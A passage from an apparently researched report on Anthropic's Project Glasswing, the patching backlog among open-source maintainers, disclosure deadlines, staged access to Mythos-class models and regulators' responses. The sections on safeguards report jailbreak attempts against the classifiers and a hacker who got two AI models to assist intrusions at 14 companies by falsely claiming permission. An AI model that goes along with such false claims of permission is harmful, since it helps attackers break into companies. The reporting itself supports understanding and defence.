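The 530 only partly overlap with the 1,094. Anthropic had sent 1,129 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them, and the 530 include the 175 of these that the model rated as serious. The other 355 or so had been reviewed. Adding the 827 confirmed serious flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported gives about 1,182, more than the 1,094 that reviewers had supposedly confirmed. One likely reason is that the 1,094 includes only flaws that the model itself had rated serious, while reviewers may have raised the rating of others.

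Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in their 90 days. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had missed those patches. Maintainers were also overloaded, and several told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity. Some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They were also getting large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

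Schneier found this unconvincing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had patches and complained that Anthropic would not release the details.

The first explanation, the early date, probably accounts for only part of the low number. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May, and the 90 days had run out for all of them by late August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, they would cover only about two-fifths of them. The real shortfall was smaller, because some of the 1,596 were false alarms or duplicates that needed no patch of their own.

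### Companies repaired their own code faster

Anthropic reported in the same update that Project Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first month. Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into a release, and Microsoft expected its patch numbers to keep growing for some time.

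This shows that companies were releasing more patches. Anthropic took it as evidence that patched software was reaching users much more quickly, but customers still had to install the patches, and more patches mean more installation work.

Companies could repair many flaws in their own code even with a publicly available model. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans code and suggests fixes, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. In open-source projects, Anthropic knew of only 97 patches for the flaws it had reported. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the customers chose what to scan and what to fix.

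Suppose the shop's payment company finds a flaw in its own software. It pays engineers who know the code, and it can tell them to fix the flaw before doing anything else. If the flaw is in a free library that one volunteer maintains in the evenings, the company's report joins a queue, and nobody can order the volunteer to work faster. Firefox is open-source too, but Mozilla employs people to work on it, so paid staff seem to matter more than whether the code is open.

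Anthropic is an example of what a company can do with money and unlimited use of its own models. It said in November that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). However, a "security issue" can be much less serious than a vulnerability.

### About 150 more organisations

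On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they meet its security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries poorly represented in the first group. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

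Anthropic also said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before releasing it.

Anthropic also let partners share their findings with outside security teams, regulators, maintainers and the press, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. This helps when several companies use the same faulty code and only one of them is a partner.

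Anthropic had promised a public report on the programme's lessons and repairs by 6 July. The May update covered part of this, but Anthropic does not seem to have published a fuller report in July. It gave new totals on 6 October. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans had added 5,500 in open-source software by October. People had so far rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as serious.

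The partners' figures came from a survey that only some of them answered. Anthropic expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher", but the partners that answered may have been the ones with the most to report. The figures also count only flaws found, so they don't show how many the partners had repaired. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced new help for infrastructure and open-source projects and admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

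### The backlog in November

Anthropic has published running totals for open-source software on a public dashboard since May. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied some of the first totals to a security mailing list, so they can be compared with the November figures. The table covers flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
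|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without an outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 of these flaws a week, while the number of reports grew by about 150 a week. Some of the unreviewed reports will turn out to be wrong, so not all 4,458 need a patch, but a maintainer still has to read them to find out.

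The 5,087 reports average fewer than eight per project. That average can understate the work a project faces, because projects differ widely in size and Anthropic is only one of many organisations and people sending reports.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is less encouraging. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted only 217 repairs, 15 more than in September. It took its figures from Anthropic's ledger, which lists each flaw separately. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German technology site, explains that the 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The wider count was 421 in September, so maintainers patched about 200 more flaws in two months. It is a better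 measure of repair, although outsiders can't check all of it while many of the flaws remain secret.

Reviewers were also a bottleneck. They had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 through the reviewed route. Some of the rest were already known or not worth fixing. Others were real, and Anthropic said it lacked the capacity to report them.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. This is good for users, but it shows that other people, who could just as well be attackers, can find the same flaws while a report is waiting.

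Garrity also compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for flaws that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them serious, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Anthropic reports the worst-looking flaws first, so a high share from Claude is expected. Even so, a volunteer with one free evening can't tell which report to read first if nearly all of them are rated serious.

### Reports without a human check

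In October Anthropic started OSS Scanner, the free service that sent curl 45 reports. It sends findings directly to open-source projects without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that people had managed to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

The service removes the delay by leaving the checking to maintainers. Projects have to sign up, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as a service for projects that can already keep up with confirmed serious reports. The restriction is sensible, but it means the service does little for the projects struggling most to keep up.

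KIberblick notes that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Its developers therefore no longer keep these flaws secret while they work on them. This probably adds little risk for users, since almost all of curl's recent flaws have been minor, but it would be riskier for a project with more dangerous flaws.

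### Money, and patches written by AI

OpenAI also began helping with repairs. On 22 June it announced Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to make open-source software safer (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). It also planned to give more defenders access to Astra's advanced abilities through its Daybreak Blue programme, which should help them find and fix flaws. But maintainers who already have too many reports need help with those before they look for more flaws.

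Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Anthropic also supported Akrites and Gold Eagle, two joint efforts to fix flaws. The fund is almost nine times the size of Anthropic's original $4 million in donations, but those were cash. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch but not for a volunteer's time to review it.

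Drafting patches has become cheap. An OpenAI system built 948 working exploits for the Linux kernel and wrote a patch for each flaw it had used, all in a single run that cost $1.2 million (Markovic, 2026, *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*). Each exploit cost less than $1,300 on average, including the patches.

Someone still has to check that the patches are good. One fix that OSS Scanner suggested for curl would have created a vulnerability. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. Automatic tests can catch some mistakes, but the maintainers are responsible for the code afterwards, so they have good reason to read it first.

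### Shorter deadlines

On 16 November Anthropic announced that it would give maintainers much less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will normally publish serious ones after 30 days and others after 45. Once a patch is out, it will wait 30 days before giving full technical details, down from 45. If maintainers don't answer, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days, down from 30.

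Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old rules were based on the assumptions that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently and that fixes "moved at human speed". AI models have changed both of these conditions. If other models are likely to find a flaw within weeks, withholding it for three months mainly hides it from people who could use the information to protect themselves.

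Anthropic says it is seeing more of these rediscoveries but gives no figures. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The rise in duplicates, from 2 in September to over 1,600 in November, therefore mostly shows that Claude kept finding the same bugs. VulnCheck seems to have misread the rise as a sign that others were finding the flaws first. The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence of that, though the number is small.

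The case against shorter deadlines is that they don't give a volunteer any more free time to write a fix. If the order page's maintainer misses the deadline, the thief and the shopkeeper learn about the flaw on the same day. The thief can start writing an exploit, while the shopkeeper can only switch the page off or leave it running and risk an attack.

Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which is well within 30 days. But that average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had patched, and most were still unpatched. By November, maintainers had not yet responded to 1,452 of Anthropic's reports. Some reports of serious flaws were still secret even after the 90-day limit, and Anthropic gave those maintainers a final 30 days.

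Anthropic's new policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows 14 extra days for maintainers who are making progress. Anthropic still tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports, and it will negotiate separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run infrastructure. The deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow.

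Google is moving in the same direction, but more slowly. Its Project Zero team, which looks for zero-days, will publish details of a bug 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists, according to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026). The team will shorten the deadline to 30 days in 2028.

The shorter limit makes sense for companies with paid engineers, who can usually meet it. But it could leave users worse off when a project's maintainers have stopped answering messages, at least until someone else writes the patch.

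### What an ordinary organisation can do

The shopkeeper can't review code or write patches. Anthropic's advice to organisations like the shop is mostly to install updates sooner, and the company acknowledges that this advice isn't new.

An organisation with many systems can't install every fix at once, so it has to decide which come first. Anthropic recommends starting with the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the American cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. The organisation should treat any of these flaws on its network as an emergency. For the rest, Anthropic suggests EPSS, a public scoring system that estimates each day how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days.

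VulnCheck's figures support this order. Of 442 published flaws that it traced to Anthropic, it knew of only two that attackers had used. One was in Ghost, a program for running websites, and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. A shop that used Ghost would have had to fix that flaw at once, but could have left many of the others for the next routine update. But the list of known attacks is always incomplete, and attackers may soon start using other flaws.

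Large organisations often test a patch before they install it, in case it breaks something. Anthropic advises them to shorten this testing, which means more broken pages but fewer break-ins. That is probably worthwhile for a shoe shop, but it is a harder decision for a hospital. Small businesses usually do best to let their software or hosting company install security updates automatically.

Other precautions help even when no patch exists. Anthropic points to long-standing government guidance, such as using safer default settings, asking for a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs. If a thief steals the shopkeeper's password, the second check may still keep the thief out. If that fails, the logs can show which orders the thief saw.

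Developers can make updating easier and keep reminding people who run old versions. Getting updates to users is hardest when the code is inside other products. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that could have let a thief run a fake website that looked genuine. The library's developers have patched it, but each manufacturer has to put the new version into its own products, and then the owners have to update them. Anthropic's figure of 629 patches is for those that maintainers have released. Nobody has published how many users have installed them.

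### Proving software safe in advance

The longer-term hope is to write software without these flaws. One way is formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that a program can't misbehave in a particular way, and a computer checks every step. A proof covers every input within its stated limits, while ordinary testing tries many inputs and may miss the one that causes trouble, as it did five million times with FFmpeg.

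Until recently, formal verification took far too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found, as Anthropic explains in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

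This could ease the shortage of reviewers. A person has to read an AI-written patch to judge whether it works, but a computer can check an AI-written proof. People then only need to check that the proof is about the right thing.

That can be difficult, because a proof guarantees only the properties its author wrote down. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Memory errors made up most of the flaws in the April report, so ruling them out would be a big gain. But such a proof wouldn't stop the order page from showing one customer's orders to another. Preventing that would require someone to state precisely who may see which orders and prove that the program always follows the rule.

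Developers also have to update the proof when they change the code, though cheap AI-written proofs should make that much easier. Shops, banks and hospitals use far more software than these 123 libraries, and much of it is old and was never designed with proofs in mind. For most of it, the main defence for years will still be finding and patching flaws one at a time.

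## Does holding back powerful models buy time?

Holding back Mythos Preview bought some time. A rival was selling a model with fairly similar abilities about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, but nearly five months passed before anyone could download one that built exploits almost as well. Companies with their own security engineers got a lot done in those months. Volunteer maintainers and organisations that are slow to install updates benefited much less.

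### Anthropic's case for staged access

Under Anthropic's April plan, selected defenders would use the model first, and everyone else would get models of this class once safeguards were ready. In August Anthropic said the purpose was to give defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models went on general sale or reached attackers.

Suppose the shoe shop's payment company and the thief got the model on the same day. The thief would need only one useful flaw. The company would have to find that flaw, write a patch and get it installed before the thief attacked. With a few months' start, the company could search its software first and remove many of the flaws that the thief's copy of the model would later find. This works best if the same model tends to find the same flaws each time, and the large number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger suggests it often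 does.

The plan can succeed even if rivals catch up quickly, as Clark expected them to, but only if defenders use the time well and attackers don't already have something equally good.

### General release after nine weeks

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use. Approved defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the safeguards on security work. Anthropic expected them to find it about as good as Mythos Preview or somewhat better, at less than half the price.

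Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 isn't capable enough to complete the riskiest requests.

The classifiers cover biology and chemistry as well as hacking. They also screen for distillation, because a competitor could train a model on Fable 5's answers to copy its abilities, then release that model without safeguards.

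In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks with the classifiers on, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers. Participants in a bug bounty programme tried for more than 1,000 hours and found no "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such techniques out, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them. Partly for this reason, it keeps business customers' data on these models for 30 days.

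Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious, and they sometimes block harmless requests. They were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but that average includes sessions where people used Fable 5 for spreadsheets and essays. People who work in security will trigger them far more often.

US government restrictions led Anthropic to suspend both models soon after the launch, and it later restored them.

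In October, Amodei defended the delay in a reply to a critic at the advocacy group Encode AI. He said Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

Holding the model back probably delayed its release by less than the four months between February and June, since any new model needs some testing first. Anthropic has held back the hacking ability for longer. The public got the rest of the model in June, but only people Anthropic has approved can still use that ability.

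### Who can use what

On 21 August Anthropic started letting more customers benefit from Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to it. Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, can run the model in the background and return a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer can't ask the model to build an exploit. A list of flaws in someone else's software could still help an attacker. Anthropic says the tool is for scanning code that the customer owns.

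Direct access widened on 6 October, when Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program. Previously, everyone the programme approved got the same level of access to the company's weaker models, with loosened safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which now include a Mythos model.

| Access | Who can get it | Security work it allows | Target time for a decision |
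|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, no approval | The general public | Everyday work such as reviewing code and patching known problems | None needed |
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software and checking whether flaws are real | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test defences by attacking them, with up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests and building exploits | Two weeks, but longer at present |
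| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and bank transfers, with up to 25 users each | The riskiest authorised tests | None set |

Anthropic moved Project Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier, where it reviews each new applicant with the US government. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

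The shopkeeper can use Fable to review the shop's own code. The volunteer who maintains the order-page software can apply for Defense Access by showing an identity document, and may have to take a live selfie. If the shop hires a testing firm to try to break in, the firm needs Red Team Access and a separate approval to work for clients. A small firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.

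Individual researchers therefore can't use the tier that allows building exploits, however skilled they are. This fits Anthropic's reasons for withholding the model, but it excludes some of the people who have traditionally found serious flaws.

### Did rivals make the restriction pointless?

Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, raised this objection in April, arguing that there was no reason to think Mythos Preview was unique and noting that OpenAI was already restricting its own model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The blog also argued that decisions about releasing such models are too important to leave to one company. Anthropic has limited staff and will miss things, and if it misses a flaw in a hospital's software, the people who suffer will have had no say.

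By the end of April the public could buy GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's first tests. Fortune (2026) had already reported that some researchers thought smaller, freely available models might be able to do much of what Mythos could. If they were right, attackers could get many of the same capabilities elsewhere even while Anthropic held Mythos back.

But the other models were worse at writing working exploits, the ability that had worried Anthropic most. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, opposed the government's restrictions on Fable and Mythos and thought Anthropic had played up Mythos's abilities. He told Tech Policy Press that Mythos was "probably the best model for bug finding" but not an "unbeatable cyber God". Even so, he said it was really good at writing working exploits and pointed out that Anthropic had never released Mythos itself to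 the public.

GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, so the restriction was still worth something after April, though less than before.

### Telling a thief from a tester

A security tester and a thief may ask a model for the same thing. Only the tester has the owner's permission, but the model can't determine that from the request.

Uren gives an example from the security firm OALABS, which obtained the working files of a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was not especially skilled. He often gave the models only vague instructions, and he told them he had permission to do the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its rules and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing more about the person asking.

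This is a good argument against relying on a model to judge what its users tell it, but a weaker one against the arrangement Anthropic has used since June. Fable's classifiers block a broad range of security requests from everyone, so a false claim of permission should help much less. Anthropic looks into who applicants are and what they do before it loosens the safeguards.

Restricting access burdens honest users, who have to identify themselves and wait, and who may still run into blocks after approval. Identity checks can also fail, since a criminal might use someone else's documents or take over an approved account. The risk of takeover is presumably why Anthropic requires extra login security even in the lowest tier.

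### The defenders left outside

Project Glasswing began with large technology companies, which already had some of the best security teams in the world. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that the programme appeared to leave out big makers of industrial control equipment such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. Their products run power grids, water treatment plants and factories.

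IAPS also doubted that open-source projects would benefit much. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, and many projects pay little or nothing to people who report flaws. An independent researcher would have had to spend thousands of dollars to help a volunteer maintainer. The researcher could make more by selling a dangerous flaw to criminals or a government.

Anthropic addressed some of this in June by expanding the programme to power, water and healthcare organisations. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The larger programme still covered only a small fraction of the organisations attackers might target.

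Selective access also gives the AI companies power over other businesses. Security firms used to compete mainly through their staff, data and equipment, but now they also need a good model, and the AI companies help decide who gets one. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the industry. Two firms with equally good staff could have very different tools because one passed Anthropic's review sooner.

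The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* goes further, arguing that the current restrictions are excessive and probably bad for security in the long run. It accepts that keeping attackers out may be part of the solution, but says the restrictions concentrate control of AI in a few Silicon Valley companies and draw attention away from strengthening the systems that attackers will target.

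The October tiers partly address this objection, because a lone maintainer can now apply and may get an answer in two days. But they came about five weeks after Z.ai published the parameters of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. During those weeks, both independent researchers and thieves could download GLM-5.3, but the researchers could not yet apply to Anthropic for a Mythos model.

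### Uren's "unwinnable battle"

On 26 June, under a headline about open-weight models making the Mythos debate moot, Uren argued that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals was "an unwinnable battle". He thought governments should instead prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 running on their desktop computer. He wanted less effort put into safeguards and export bans and more into making government and company systems harder to attack.

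His evidence at the time was weaker than his conclusion. He relied partly on an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model that did well on structured security tasks but was worse than the leading closed models at finding and exploiting flaws. He acknowledged that nobody could simply tell an open-weight model to run a whole hacking campaign, though such models could speed up experts' work. He also argued that ordinary hacking no longer needed the best models, and the case of the 14 companies supports this.

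GLM-5.3 made his argument much stronger about two months later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's two-week delay with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if an American company checks every customer's identity, it can't control what people do with downloaded copies of GLM-5.3.

Uren is right that restrictions can't keep an ability from criminals forever, and Anthropic never said they could. In April, Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread and gave that as a reason to start the defensive work early.

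Strengthening systems also takes time, which restrictions can help provide. The two policies conflict mainly because they need the same money and attention. IAPS recommends both. Its proposals include a version of Project Glasswing for industrial equipment, as well as government payments to people who find and fix flaws in open-source software. It cites a German programme that pays researchers to report flaws and maintainers to fix them. Since repair was the main bottleneck in 2026, paying maintainers would probably help more than giving them another scanner.

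### The gap as preparation time

AISI estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. This suggests a more modest aim for restrictions, which is to give defenders time to prepare for new kinds of attack before open-weight models catch up, as they always do. The Decoder reported AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare as the gap shrinks.

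It also reopens with each new generation of models. By December, approved defenders could use models well beyond Mythos Preview, and no open-weight model had matched the best of them. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, defenders can keep searching with better tools than attackers can download. The battle Uren describes may be unwinnable, but a permanent lead of a few months would still help anyone able to act on it.

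Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back was still in question in late June, when Nick Gillespie discussed it with Clark in an interview for Reason. Clark's April forecast supports only a limited defence of the decision. If other companies would have similar systems within months, and Chinese developers would later give them away, Anthropic could only delay the danger, and the value of the delay depends on how people used it.

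### How long was the head start?

Counting from 7 April, the answer depends on what the attacker could use instead.

An attacker who could get past a rival's safeguards had to wait about three weeks for a fairly similar model, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closer match, came out after eleven weeks, though at first only to a small group of partners.

An attacker who needed a model without effective safeguards had to wait much longer. GLM-5.3's parameters came out after nearly five months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, came out after about seven. IAPS had come close to predicting this. Using an estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, it concluded that adversaries could reach Mythos Preview's level by November 2026 or sooner.

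So the head start lasted weeks against the most capable attackers and five to seven months against most others. Some partners had a little longer because they started using the model several weeks before Anthropic announced it.

These figures compare the restriction with an unrestricted release in April. The restriction would have gained less time compared with a release that month with whatever safeguards Anthropic had. But holding the model back may have slowed the Chinese developers, because they had no answers from it to copy. Nobody has shown whether it did.

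### What people could do with the time

Three weeks is enough for a large software company to search its most important code and begin repairs, as Glasswing's partners did in their first month. In five months, the company could fix many more flaws if it had engineers to spare.

Volunteer maintainers could do less with the head start. Thousands of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects still had no patch in November, two months after GLM-5.3 became available to download. The head start had run out before those flaws were fixed, although attackers would still have to find them.

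Operators of power grids, water systems and factories had the least time to spare. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations with industrial systems, in which only 15 per cent installed patches at least once a month. In most sectors, organisations patched every three months or less often. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and a similar share worried about having to stop operations. An operator that patches every three months would get only one or two chances in five months, and could use them only if the equipment's maker had already written the patches.

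Anthropic used the nine weeks before the general release to build Fable 5's classifiers. The classifiers help only while attackers have no better alternative, so they matter more for the new abilities each model brings than for those already publicly available in GLM-5.3.

The shopkeeper couldn't use the head start until somebody released a patch, and then had to install it quickly. IAPS cites data showing that the average time between a flaw's publication and the first confirmed attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The latest figure may exaggerate the change, because a flaw published in 2026 that attackers first use in 2028 can't be in the data yet. Even so, a payment company that spent five months quietly fixing its software could leave the shop with only a few days to install the patch.

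## How did governments and financial regulators respond?

Governments mostly responded to AI hacking in 2026 by giving advice. They warned banks first and then everyone else, and they accepted voluntary promises from the AI companies. The main exception was a US order in June that required Anthropic to block foreigners' access to its two newest models. The government lifted the order 18 days later.

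| When | Measure | Legal force | Aimed at AI hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Binding | No |
| 7 April | US officials warn the heads of large banks | Advice | Yes |
| 15 May | British authorities tell financial firms how to prepare | Advice on meeting existing rules | Yes |
| 2 June | US executive order on advanced AI | Voluntary for AI companies | Partly |
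| 12 to 30 June | US export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding | Yes |
| 22 June | Warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies | Advice | Yes |
| 30 June | Anthropic's commitments to the US government | Voluntary | Yes |
| By October | The US National Security Agency asks AI companies to pause cryptography research | A request that may become a rule | Only code-breaking |
| December | Planned European investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | Would rest on binding powers | Mainly the companies' control of their own AI agents |

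### Why banks came first

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the chief executives of several large US banks on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They arranged the meeting at short notice, though many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they called in the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon couldn't attend, but his bank had access to the model because it was the only bank among Project Glasswing's launch partners.

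Regulators class all these banks as systemically important, because trouble at one could spread through the world's financial system. If hackers shut down the shoe shop, its customers can buy shoes elsewhere, but a week-long shutdown of the shop's bank would stop the shop and thousands of other businesses from paying their staff and suppliers. Banks also rely on old computer systems, which worried cybersecurity experts (Insurance Journal, 2026).

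Anthropic had not described any flaws in banks' own systems. The closest example was a browser exploit that would have let a hacker's website read data from another site the victim used, such as a bank's.

Regulators could also reach banks easily, because they already send examiners into them and in recent years have made them hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks. No official has similar authority over the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The former acting US cyber director Walden (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI can hack nearly anything and we aren’t ready*, thought the weakest points were water and power systems run by state and local agencies with little money. She wanted investment to go there because big companies were better able to modernise on their own.

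Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. He said Bessent and Powell had gone through the risks to make sure the bankers knew about them, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He also said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic described the delay as its own decision. The two accounts may both be partly true, since Anthropic had discussed the model with officials before the announcement, but in either case the delay was voluntary.

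Other countries followed within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April. By 12 April the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the British Treasury were holding urgent talks with banks and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026). The Bank of England also put Mythos on the agenda of a standing group in which regulators and financial firms plan for disruption, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). At the request of the Bank of England's governor, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, according to CMS's *AI and cyber risk* (2026).

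### What supervisors asked of the banks

American officials wanted banks to take precautions but did not publish a list of demands, while the British authorities put theirs in writing. On 22 April the Bank of England and industry representatives said the financial sector was prepared for Mythos and similar models. On 15 May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury issued a less reassuring joint statement. They wrote that the best current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, and that firms which had neglected basic security would become "progressively more exposed".

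They wanted boards to understand the risk well enough to decide what to spend on it, including on replacing systems that their makers no longer support. Firms should be able to sort through and fix large numbers of flaws quickly, using automation where it made sense, without causing new breakdowns. They should limit access to their systems and consider AI defences that work as fast as an AI attack. They should also check whether they had suitable insurance and be able to recover quickly if an attack succeeded.

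The authorities also held firms responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers' software and from open-source code. This is sensible because a bank's own programmers write only part of the software it runs. But even a careful bank has to wait for overloaded volunteers to patch the open-source libraries it uses. Banks could pay for that work, though the authorities didn't mention this in their statement.

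The authorities said in a footnote that they did not intend to create new expectations. Any legal force the advice has comes from operational resilience rules that already applied to these firms. A bank that ignored the advice might therefore face action under those rules, but the authorities set no new deadline or test.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) addressed business leaders in general. They expected the best AI models to exceed what industry was prepared for, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Clark had made a similar prediction about rival models in April.

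They recommended five things:

1. Connect fewer systems to the internet, and isolate those that don't need to be reachable.
2. Install security updates faster, especially on industrial and other operational systems that go a long time between updates.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
4. Limit who can use critical systems, and require strong proof of identity.
5. Prepare for break-ins before they happen, and practise containing them.

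The agencies acknowledged that none of this was new, but they wanted to change who took responsibility for it. They told boards to treat security as a business risk and to make sure their defences would work in a real attack, not just that they existed. They also told organisations to use AI themselves to find flaws earlier and respond faster. The New Zealand NCSC's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) was blunter about the near future and told organisations to expect a significant increase in flaws and incidents.

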